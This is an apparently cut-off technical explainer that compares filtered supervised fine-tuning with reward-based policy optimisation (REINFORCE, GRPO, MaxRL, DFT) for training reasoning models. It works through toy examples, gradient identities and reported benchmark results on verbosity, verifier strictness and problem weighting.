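# Likelihood versus reward in training reasoning models: why supervised training on correct traces can fall behind policy optimisation

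## What does each method train the model to do?

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. They first learn from a very large body of text, and later training (post-training) improves them at particular kinds of work. When a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and programming, developers have two main ways to do post-training. The first is to let the model attempt many problems and train it to reproduce the attempts with right answers. This applies maximum likelihood, the usual principle of supervised learning, which is to choose the model that makes a given set of examples as probable as possible. The second is reinforcement learning, which scores every attempt and adjusts the model to raise its average score.

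Both methods use traces and a verifier. A *trace* is the full text a model writes for a problem, including its reasoning and final answer. A *verifier* is a program that checks a trace's final answer and returns pass or fail.

### How a model assigns a probability to a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each point it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the problem and the text so far. The sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole trace $y$ for a problem $x$ is therefore a product, which Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, write as

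$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training changes), $y_t$ for the $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. A three-token trace with token probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Real traces run to hundreds or thousands of tokens and the product becomes extremely small, so training code works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For the three-token trace, the sum is −0.11 − 0.69 − 0.22 = −1.02.

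The sum counts every token equally, including filler phrases, line breaks and brackets as well as the tokens that state the answer. To make a trace more probable, training has to make each of its tokens more probable given the tokens before it. The probabilities at each position add up to one, so raising the probability of these tokens lowers the probability of others.

### What the verifier checks

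The verifier checks a much smaller part of the trace. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes the usual design for mathematics, in which a program extracts the final answer, normalises it, and tests whether it is equivalent to a reference answer. For code, the program runs the model's solution against tests.

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) uses a simple rule to reward traces. Each problem has one integer as its answer. A program takes the last integer on an answer line; failing that, the last one inside a LaTeX box; failing that, the last integer anywhere in the trace. An exact match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. A trace that reaches the limit of 4,352 tokens also earns 0. Below that limit, neither length nor the quality of the reasoning affects the reward, so a trace with faulty reasoning still earns 1 if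 it reaches the right number.

The *pass rate* for a problem is the probability that one sampled trace passes. Writing $r(x,y)$ for the verifier's reward, 1 or 0, it is the total probability the model gives to passing traces:

$$\text{pass}_\theta(x) = \sum_{y:\, r(x,y)=1} p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

A related measure, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled traces passes. With independent samples it equals $1-(1-\text{pass}_\theta(x))^k$.

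### A running example

Suppose that one problem, invented for illustration, has just four possible outputs.

| Output | Description | Probability | Length | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | short and correct | 0.2 | 200 tokens | pass |
| B | verbose and correct | 0.4 | 2,000 tokens | pass |
| C | correct, in an odd format | 0.1 | 200 tokens | pass |
| D | wrong | 0.3 | – | fail |

The pass rate is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7, and pass@4 is $1-0.3^4$, or about 0.99. A real model spreads its probability over far more texts than anyone could list, but the example uses four to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

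Counting C as correct is an assumption. Gupta and Joshi point out that "1/2" and "0.5" are equal, but a checker that compares strings may treat them as different. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) reports that four implementations, given identical inputs, accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were certifiably equivalent to the reference. A lenient rule like Chaudhry's would probably pass C, but a strict one would fail it and lower the pass rate to 0.6.

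### The two objectives

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) starts from a fixed set $D$ of problems paired with target traces, and maximises the sum of their log-probabilities:

$$J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

The targets can be *teacher traces*, written by a stronger model or a person, or the model's own attempts. *Filtered fine-tuning*, also called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, RFT or RAFT, is SFT on sampled traces that passed the verifier. The formula contains no reward. The verifier is used before training to select the traces in $D$, and the training objective is then to make every token of those traces more probable. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, sums up the principle as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed".

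*Reward training*, also known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), maximises the expected reward of the model's own samples:

$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{pass}_\theta(x)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, first over traces sampled from the model and then over problems. With a pass-or-fail reward, the objective is the average pass rate, as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The objective does not use a set $D$. It depends on the parameters $\theta$ through sampling, because changing $\theta$ changes which traces the model is likely to write. In the running example, the objective is 0.7, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when the probability of D falls to zero.

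That objective is hard to optimise directly because the reward comes from an outside program and can't be differentiated. The standard solution is the *policy gradient*. The trainer samples traces, computes the direction in parameter space that would raise each trace's log-probability, and weights that direction by the trace's reward. REINFORCE, the basic form, uses the reward itself as the weight. Other methods use an *advantage*, which is the reward relative to a baseline, such as the average reward for the same problem. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce these methods to four steps: pick a question, sample some answers, compute a weight for each, and apply a supervised-learning update with those weights. Described this way, reward training looks much like SFT, and the similarity can be expressed exactly in mathematical terms.

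### One round of filtered fine-tuning

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) divides a round into sampling, filtering and fine-tuning. In the running example, if ten samples matched the model's probabilities exactly, they would include two copies of A, four of B, one of C and three of D.

1. The verifier checks all ten. Seven pass.
2. The trainer discards the three copies of D. The other seven traces become the dataset.
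3. The trainer adjusts the parameters to raise the summed log-probability of those seven, which starts at 2 log 0.2 + 4 log 0.4 + log 0.1 ≈ −9.19. It usually goes over the data more than once; Chaudhry tried two, four and eight passes.

The developer can stop there or start a new round by sampling from the improved model. With many samples, the kept traces follow the *success-conditioned distribution*, which is the sampling model's distribution over traces, restricted to those that pass and rescaled to sum to one.

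Practice differs from this sketch in a few ways. Ten samples per problem is a small number. Chaudhry drew 192, and Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), who named RFT in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, drew 100. Many developers also remove duplicates, which changes the proportions. Yuan and colleagues kept one trace for each distinct list of equations, which cut the average number of correct traces per question from 53.3 to 5.25 for a 7-billion-parameter model. The running example skips this step. Problems the model already solves also supply most of the data. In Chaudhry's mixed-difficulty set, about a third of the 100 problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept traces, and five problems supplied none.

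### One GRPO step

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the policy-gradient method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate the baseline. GRPO dispenses with that second model and compares each trace with the others sampled for the same problem. Write $\bar r$ for the average reward in the group and $s$ for the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around that average. A trace with reward $r_i$ then gets the advantage

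$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}.$$

Take the same ten traces, with the same verdicts.

1. The rewards are seven 1s and three 0s, with mean 0.7 and standard deviation $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3}\approx0.46$.
2. Each of the seven passing traces gets an advantage of 0.3/0.46, about +0.65. Each copy of D gets −0.7/0.46, about −1.53.
3. Every token in a trace takes on that trace's advantage as its weight. The trainer changes the parameters a little, in the direction that raises the log-probability of the seven and lowers that of the three.
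4. The trainer throws all ten traces away and samples a new group from the changed model.

The fourth step makes the method *on-policy*, meaning that it trains on traces sampled from the current version of the model rather than from an earlier version or another model. Implementations often make several small updates on one batch, so the later updates use traces from a slightly older version. GRPO therefore limits how much any update can gain by moving probabilities away from their values at sampling time. Many versions also add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Chaudhry made one update per batch and set the penalty to zero.

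When all the traces in a group pass, or all fail, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to that step. Filtered fine-tuning also has nothing to train on when every trace fails, but it keeps all the traces when every one passes.

Training takes many small steps. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 traces for each of 32 problems per step.

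### History, and a puzzle

Filtered fine-tuning came first. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a 6-billion-parameter model write one trace per question, kept the traces that ended in the right answer, and fine-tuned the original model on them. They then repeated the loop, using the improved model to write the new traces. The model learned nothing from questions it could not solve, so they added a second attempt with the correct answer in the prompt. They also noted that their loop approximates a policy gradient. The RFT of Yuan and colleagues (2023) used a single round with many samples, and raised one model from 35.9% to 41.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Later that year Singh and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, returned to repeated rounds with ReST-EM, on larger models and competition mathematics. The term RLVR dates from *Tulu 3* (2024), and DeepSeek-R1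 popularised the approach in January 2025. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with GRPO and no SFT beforehand, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek-R1 used a longer pipeline. After one stage of reward training, the developers sampled traces from the model, kept correct ones, and used about 600,000 of them for SFT before a further stage of reward training.

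Developers have used the two methods side by side, sometimes on the same model, and both methods draw on the same information. In the running example, the verifier returns seven passes and three fails whichever method the developer has chosen, and it gives no further information about what a good trace looks like. The results can still differ. Xiong and colleagues got a refined version of filtered fine-tuning to within a point of GRPO on two models. Chaudhry gave both methods the same problems and the same verifier, but sampled the filtered traces only once, and found GRPO ahead by 8 to 11 points.

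## When are the two methods the same update?

Filtered fine-tuning and REINFORCE move a model's parameters in the same direction when a developer samples traces from the current model and takes a single step on the ones that pass. This result is exact, and it narrows down the possible causes of a gap like the one Chaudhry measured. The proof takes a few lines of calculus and is easier to follow after separating two quantities that are both called likelihood.

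### Two quantities called likelihood

SFT maximises the log-probability of particular traces. This differs from the log pass rate, $\log \text{pass}_\theta(x)$, which is the log-probability of producing any trace that passes. In the running example, the log-probability of B is log 0.4 ≈ −0.92, while the log pass rate is log 0.7 ≈ −0.36.

The probability of B and the pass rate can move in opposite directions. Suppose training raised B from 0.4 to 0.5 and D from 0.3 to 0.35, but cut A from 0.2 to 0.05. The pass rate would drop to 0.65 even though B had become more likely. A model that always wrote A would have a perfect pass rate but give B a probability of zero, which is the worst possible score if B is the training target.

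*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* treats the log pass rate as an ordinary log-likelihood. The data are a problem and its reference answer, and the reasoning is a hidden variable. The probability of the answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the traces that reach it, which is the pass rate. Davis and Recht, however, see no natural way to read the log pass rate as a maximum-likelihood estimator when several different answers count as correct. They compare that case to classification problems in which one picture may have several acceptable labels. For mathematics problems with a single reference answer, the two accounts agree.

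### From the pass rate to a supervised update

Write $\nabla$ for the gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest. A standard identity relates the gradient of a probability to the gradient of its logarithm: $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. The pass rate is a sum of probabilities, so applying the identity to each term gives

$$\nabla\, \text{pass}_\theta(x) = \sum_{y:\,r(x,y)=1} p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

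This is the REINFORCE update. Now take the log pass rate instead. The same identity says that its gradient is the gradient above divided by the pass rate:

$$\nabla \log \text{pass}_\theta(x) = \sum_{y:\,r(x,y)=1} \frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\text{pass}_\theta(x)}\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;\big|\;y \text{ passes}\big].$$

The gradient of the log pass rate is the average log-probability gradient over the success-conditioned distribution, which is the model's distribution over traces given that they pass. An SFT step computes this average from a batch of correct samples. Davis and Recht derived this gradient identity in 2025, and it is the first theorem in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*.

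The derivation assumes that the samples come from the model as it currently is. Russo makes the assumption explicit. He freezes the model that wrote the traces at parameters $\theta_0$, treats its success-conditioned distribution as a fixed target, and lets a separate copy with parameters $\theta$ learn to imitate it. At the moment training starts, when $\theta=\theta_0$, his Lemma 5.1 gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid \text{pass})}\big[\log p_\theta(y)\big]\Big|_{\theta=\theta_0} = \frac{1}{\rho(\theta_0)}\,\nabla_\theta\,\rho(\theta)\Big|_{\theta=\theta_0},$$

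where $\rho$ is the overall pass rate. The factor $1/\rho$ is a positive number, and a change of step size can absorb it. Russo concludes that REINFORCE is a special case of filtered fine-tuning, the case in which the developer draws new samples after every step. From the second step on the same traces, the model has moved away from $\theta_0$ and the identity no longer holds.

### The first step on the running example

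The identity is easy to check on a toy model with one adjustable number, a logit, for each of the four outputs. The model exponentiates the logits and rescales them into probabilities that sum to 1. Calculus gives the REINFORCE push on an output's logit as its probability × (its reward − the pass rate). This is 0.2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.06 for A and 0.3 × (0 − 0.7) = −0.21 for D. Under filtered fine-tuning, the push is the output's share of the passing traces minus its current probability, which for A is 0.2/0.7 − 0.2 ≈ 0.086.

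| Output | Probability | REINFORCE | GRPO | Filtered fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, short | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.131 | 0.086 |
| B, verbose | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.262 | 0.171 |
| C, odd format | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.065 | 0.043 |
| D, wrong | 0.3 | −0.21 | −0.458 | −0.300 |

The filtered column is the REINFORCE column divided by 0.7. The GRPO column, computed for a very large group of samples, is the REINFORCE column divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, 0.458. All three updates therefore have the same direction. D becomes less likely under filtered fine-tuning, even though it never appears in the training data, because the probabilities must sum to one.

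B gets the largest push in every column. It gets a larger push than A only because it was more common to start with, since the verifier gives both the same reward. After a filtered step of size 1, the pass rate rises from 0.70 to about 0.78, and B's share of the passing probability rises from 57% to about 60%. A REINFORCE step of size 1/0.7 has exactly the same effect. On a fresh batch, then, REINFORCE with a pass-or-fail reward protects against verbosity no better than filtered fine-tuning does.

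Real models share parameters across traces instead of having a separate logit for each one, so an update that makes one trace more likely also changes the probabilities of others. The identity still holds, because the derivation made no assumption about how the parameters produce the probabilities.

### How much each problem counts

With a single problem, dividing the update by the pass rate only changes its length. With many problems, each has its own pass rate, and dividing by it changes how much each problem contributes to the total. Davis and Recht write the general objective as

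$$J_h(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{pass}_\theta(x))\big],$$

where $h$ is an increasing function. By the chain rule, each problem's pass-rate gradient enters the update with weight $h'(p)$, the slope of $h$ at that problem's pass rate $p$. They work out which $h$ belongs to which algorithm. REINFORCE has $h(p)=p$. GRPO, in the idealised case of many samples, has $h(p) = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, with slope $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

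For filtered fine-tuning, the answer depends on how the developer combines the kept traces. If all of them go into one pool, a problem with a pass rate of 0.9 supplies 90 times as many traces as one with a pass rate of 0.01. That imbalance cancels the division by $p$, and the first step matches REINFORCE across the whole problem set. Russo's lemma describes this case, with $\rho$ as the pass rate averaged over problems. If the developer instead averages within each problem first, every problem with a passing trace counts once, and the objective is close to $\log p$, with slope $1/p$. To get exactly $\log p$, Davis and Recht propose sampling each problem until it yields a set number of correct traces.

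These weights differ greatly. The right-hand half of the table below shows the push each one produces on a toy problem with two possible outputs, one right and one wrong. The pass-rate gradient for this problem is $p(1-p)$, which is small when the right answer is rare.

| Method | Weight at p = 0.01 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Push at p = 0.01 | Push at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.25 |
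| GRPO | about 10 | 2 | about 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Filtering, averaged per problem | 100 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

REINFORCE weights the two problems equally, but the hard one gets a push 25 times smaller than the medium one. Under the logarithm, the hard problem gets about twice as large a push as the medium one. GRPO falls between the two. Its weight also rises again as $p$ approaches 1, so a problem the model solves 99% of the time gets the same weight, about 10, as one it solves 1% of the time.

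Few training runs reach the ideal weight of 100. With 16 samples, a problem with a pass rate of 0.01 yields no passing trace about 85% of the time, and then it contributes nothing. Averaged over many batches, its weight is about 15 with 16 samples and about 72 with 128.

### Maximum likelihood by reinforcement learning

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* turns this dependence on sample size into a method, MaxRL. It starts from the standard series for the logarithm:

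$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is one minus pass@k. Taking gradients of both sides gives

$$\nabla \log p = \nabla\,\text{pass@}1 + \tfrac12\nabla\,\text{pass@}2 + \tfrac13\nabla\,\text{pass@}3 + \cdots$$

The first term of the series for $\log p$ has the same gradient as the pass rate $p$, so expected-reward training optimises only that term. This leaves out little on an easy problem. At $p=0.7$ the first term is −0.30, out of a total of −0.36. At $p=0.01$ it is −0.99 out of −4.61, and most of the sum lies in the later terms, which reward the model for succeeding at least once in many tries.

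A small change to REINFORCE is enough to estimate all those terms together. REINFORCE adds up the log-probability gradients of the passing traces and divides by the number of samples, $N$. MaxRL divides by the number of passing traces, $K$, and skips the problem if there are none. The second theorem in the MaxRL paper shows that the result is, on average, exactly the gradient of the series cut off after $N$ terms. Taking more samples per problem therefore brings MaxRL's objective closer to the log pass rate, as well as reducing noise, while in REINFORCE it only reduces noise.

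In practice MaxRL also subtracts a baseline, the average log-probability gradient over all the samples. A trace's advantage is then its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by that average, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If seven of ten traces pass, each passing trace gets +0.43, compared with +0.65 under GRPO. If only one passes, it gets +9, compared with +3 under GRPO and +0.9 from subtracting the average alone.

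Without the baseline, MaxRL is a form of filtered fine-tuning. It uses the same formula as the algorithm Davis and Recht analyse as rejection sampling, which draws a fixed number of traces, averages the log-probability gradient over the correct ones, and skips the problem if there are none. Their expression for that algorithm's objective equals the cut-off series. It differs from the usual filtered fine-tuning only in averaging within each problem and drawing fresh samples at every step.

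The experiments compare MaxRL with GRPO and RLOO in four settings. RLOO is a version of REINFORCE whose baseline for each trace is the average reward of the other samples. All the methods train on fresh samples, so the comparison isolates the effect of how they weight problems.

- **Image classification.** This task has one correct label per image, so the researchers could also maximise the exact likelihood. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet photo collection, with a reward of 1 for sampling the right label. REINFORCE made almost no progress from its low starting pass rate, even with many samples per image. MaxRL came close to exact maximum likelihood once it had enough samples.
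- **Mazes.** A small transformer with about 3 million parameters trained for 9,000 steps on a supply of one million different mazes. RLOO with 128 samples per maze did worse than MaxRL with 4, at every pass@k the researchers measured. GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16.
- **Repeated data.** SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small language model, trained on GSM8K for up to 50 passes over the same problems. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes. MaxRL was slower, overtook them at about 30, and ended higher. The pass@k of the other two methods fell well below that of the untrained model, while MaxRL's stayed above it for much of the run.
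- **Competition mathematics.** Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, two open models from Alibaba, trained for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 problems with 16 samples each. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO in pass@1. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, it also raised pass@k above both GRPO and the starting model.

On the Qwen3 models, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to reach the same pass@k. This saving is useful only where a reliable verifier can pick out the correct sample at test time, as with computer-checked proofs and much of programming. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, and the method so far covers only pass-or-fail rewards.

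A likelihood objective beat expected reward in these tests, so the logarithm alone does not explain why supervised training can fall behind. The logarithm can help when the objective uses the likelihood of passing and the traces are fresh.

### Which scale is best?

Davis and Recht doubt that any choice of $h$ is best in general. With a single question, the same solution maximises every increasing function of the pass rate. With many questions and a flexible enough model, a pass rate of 1 on every question maximises all of them, so the choice of $h$ affects only how the model gets there during training. They liken the dispute between GRPO and REINFORCE to the old one between log loss and hinge loss for training classifiers, where the better option varies by task, and they see no reason to prefer any rescaling to the plain pass rate.

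The MaxRL results came later and do not contradict that argument, which concerns the optimum. Training runs stop long before the pass rate reaches 1 on every problem, so the path they take towards the optimum matters a good deal. In the maze experiment, for example, RLOO did not catch up with MaxRL even with 32 times as many samples.

*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) places the logarithm in a family of objectives whose weight is $p^{-\gamma}$. Setting $\gamma=0$ gives expected reward and $\gamma=1$ gives the log pass rate. Values above 1 favour hard problems more strongly than the logarithm does, and for small $p$ the weight in GRPO behaves like $\gamma=\tfrac12$. Zheng also works out how a single batch affects the update. If one of ten samples for a problem passes, the update follows the direction of that trace, multiplied by 0.1 at $\gamma=0$, by 1 at $\gamma=1$ and by 5.5 at $\gamma=2$. A direction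 estimated from one trace is noisy, and a larger multiplier amplifies the noise along with the signal.

For that reason, Zheng treats the log pass rate as a reference point, not the optimum. The best $\gamma$ depends on the measure of success, how readily each problem's pass rate responds to training, and how much noise the run can tolerate. A developer who cares about pass@1 may do better with $\gamma$ below 1 than with $\gamma=1$. The argument is mathematical, illustrated with stylised curves, and still needs testing on trained models.

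A related idea puts the logarithm inside the reward. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) let the model sample its reasoning but not its answer. The reward is the log-probability the model gives the reference answer after that reasoning, so no verifier is needed. The gradient has a REINFORCE term for the reasoning and an SFT term that raises the probability of the reference answer.

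Training with this reward optimises the average log-probability of the reference answer over samples of reasoning, whereas the log pass rate is the logarithm of the average probability. Suppose the model writes two pieces of reasoning equally often, and the reference answer has probability 0.9 after one and 0.01 after the other. The pass rate is 0.455. Raising the 0.01 to 0.1 increases the pass rate only to 0.5, but it increases the average logarithm from −2.36 to −1.20. The reward therefore strongly penalises the model for giving the reference answer a tiny probability after any piece of reasoning.

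The results reflect that pressure. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and DeepScaleR. They measured the percentage of correct answers under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and under ordinary sampling, which measures the pass rate directly.

| Model and problems | Greedy, pass-or-fail reward | Greedy, log-probability reward | Sampled, pass-or-fail reward | Sampled, log-probability reward |
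|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 | 43.3 | 41.4 | 34.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 | 56.8 | 55.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 | 32.4 | 28.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 | 37.9 | 38.6 | 25.8 |

The log-probability reward is competitive under greedy decoding but loses 7 to 13 points under sampling. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that it makes the model spread probability over all the plausible answers, which keeps the most probable answer the same but makes individual samples less reliable. However, the models are confidently wrong much less often.

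The experiments also included long answers, such as written proofs, which no program could check. On these, the log-probability reward did exactly as well as SFT on the reference answers, because there was almost no reasoning left to train. Llama's reasoning on the proofs shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, so only the SFT term still had an effect.

### Supervised training on outside traces

So far the traces have come from the model in training. SFT on teacher traces has no such link to the model's own distribution, but one can still write it as a policy gradient, as Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, do. Let $y^\star$ be the teacher's trace. Multiplying and dividing by the model's own probability turns the SFT gradient into an average over the model's samples:

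$$\nabla\log p_\theta(y^\star\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^\star]}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[y=y^\star]$ is 1 if the sample equals the teacher's trace and 0 otherwise. Compared with REINFORCE, the reward is for reproducing that trace token for token instead of for passing, and each success is weighted by one over its probability.

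The change of reward matters even in the toy model. If SFT uses only the teacher's trace, C, the pushes on A, B, C and D are −0.2, −0.4, +0.9 and −0.3. SFT therefore pushes down B, a correct trace, harder than D, a wrong one, because B was more probable.

Wu and colleagues argue that the weight concentrates training on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and that this leads to unstable updates and overfitting. The update stays finite because a rare token's probability changes slowly with its logit. The derivative of a token's probability $p$ with respect to its logit is $p(1-p)$, and dividing by $p$ leaves $1-p$. The gradient on the target token's logit is therefore 0.99 when the token has probability 0.01, and 0.5 when it has probability 0.5.

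Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning or DFT, multiplies the loss for each token by the model's current probability for that token:

$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \text{sg}\big(p_\theta(y^\star_t\mid y^\star_{<t},x)\big)\,\log p_\theta(y^\star_t\mid y^\star_{<t},x).$$

The operator sg (stop-gradient) makes the training code treat the multiplier as a constant. The multiplier cancels the $1/p$, so DFT maximises the probability of each target token, whereas SFT maximises its logarithm. The push on the token with probability 0.01 falls from 0.99 to 0.0099. DFT applies the multiplier to each token separately because the probability of a whole trace is too small for stable arithmetic. The change takes one line of code and needs no new samples or verifier.

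MaxRL improved results by adding a factor of $1/p$, while DFT improved them by removing one. The two findings are compatible because $p$ stands for different things. In MaxRL, it is the model's chance of solving a problem by any route, so the factor gives extra weight to rare successes. In SFT, it is the model's chance of producing a particular token in someone else's text. A token may be unlikely because it carries a new idea, or only because the teacher phrases things differently. Wu and colleagues found that the tokens that still had the lowest probabilities after DFT were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let".

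The test of DFT used 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a public collection of mathematics problems. The scores are average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, with 16 samples per problem.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
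| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

On some hard benchmarks, SFT made the model worse and DFT made it better. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.9 on OlympiadBench before fine-tuning, 12.6 after SFT and 27.1 after DFT. DFT beat SFT at all four learning rates tested, so a poor choice of learning rate for SFT does not explain the difference. On the HumanEval programming test, SFT also lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 62.2 to 54.9, while DFT raised it to 67.7.

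The three models already trained on mathematics each gained more than 15 points from DFT, while LLaMA-3.2-3B gained 3.5. This fits the mechanism, since weighting tokens by the model's own probability reinforces those it is already fairly likely to write and does little for those it would almost never write. Wu and colleagues therefore expect ordinary SFT to remain better for teaching new facts. Trace quality also matters. Training on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 instead of NuminaMath-CoT raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's SFT score from 18.0 to 29.2. DFT on the same DeepSeek-R1 solutions reached 38.2.

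Wu and colleagues also tested DFT on the model's own traces. They drew four samples from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for each of 100,000 problems and kept the roughly 140,000 that passed the verifier. Filtered fine-tuning reached an average of 24.0 with the ordinary SFT loss, and DFT on samples collected in the same way reached 35.4. Changing the loss alone, with the same sampling method and verifier, therefore added 11 points. GRPO, which kept drawing fresh samples throughout training, reached 32.0, but it had only four samples per problem, a quarter of the number in the MaxRL experiments on Qwen3. The comparison also covers only one small model.

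## Why is a verbose or oddly formatted correct answer still a target under supervised training?

In filtered fine-tuning, the verifier checks only the final answer, but the loss covers every token of a trace that passes, including repeated checks and abandoned attempts. If B contains the sentence "Wait, let me check that again" four times, training makes all four copies more probable. C's odd format becomes a target in the same way.

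Real traces contain a lot of text that the answer may not have needed. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that, across five reasoning models and five benchmarks, between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the earliest step in a question's reasoning at which a trial answer matched the model's final answer. Some of this text may be useful checking, but a verifier that reads only the answer can't distinguish checking from padding.

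### The target mix

In the running example, seven traces survive the filter: two copies of A, four of B and one of C. The target mix $q$ is therefore 2/7 A, 4/7 B and 1/7 C. The average supervised loss per trace is $-\sum_y q(y)\log p_\theta(y)$, which is lowest when the model's probabilities equal $q$. A model that minimises this loss writes B, the verbose answer, 57% of the time.

| Model | A | B | C | D | Pass rate | Supervised loss |
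|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.31 |
| Copies the target mix | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Almost always writes A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.30 |

Most users would prefer the model in the last row, which always passes and nearly always uses only 200 tokens. Yet its supervised loss is two and a half times that of the untrained model, which fails 30% of the time. If the preferred model wrote A every time, its loss would be infinite.

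A little algebra shows where the extra loss comes from. The probability of a passing trace is the pass rate times the trace's share of the passing probability, so the loss splits into three terms:

$$-\sum_y q(y)\log p_\theta(y) \;=\; H(q)\;-\;\log \text{pass}_\theta\;+\;\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid \text{pass})\big).$$

The first term is the entropy of the target mix, which training cannot change. The second falls as the pass rate rises. The third is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero only when the model's passing traces have the same proportions as the training set. For the model that almost always writes A, the second term is zero and the third is 2.34.

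Pass-or-fail reward training has no counterpart to the third term. When filtered fine-tuning starts, the term and its gradient are both zero because the model itself generated the target mix, so the first step matches REINFORCE. The term begins to matter once the model's mix has moved away from the training set's.

Removing duplicates would leave one copy of each distinct trace, so B would still make up one third of the target, as would A and C.

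### What a pass-or-fail reward leaves alone

Supervised training requires the model to keep writing the verbose or oddly formatted correct answers in its training data. A pass-or-fail reward doesn't require them, but it doesn't discourage them either, because a model that always writes such answers scores as well as one that always writes concise, conventionally formatted correct answers.

Reward training can even favour B, because each update raises the most common passing output the most. In the toy model with one logit per output, following the average policy-gradient update in small steps until the pass rate reaches 0.99 raises B's share of the passing probability from 57% to about 82%. Filtered fine-tuning on the fixed set would bring that share back to 57%, because the divergence term penalises movement in either direction. In this example, supervised training therefore ends with less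 verbosity than reward training. Reward training can do better on length only if the reward or the training process treats A and B differently.

### A mild preference for short answers

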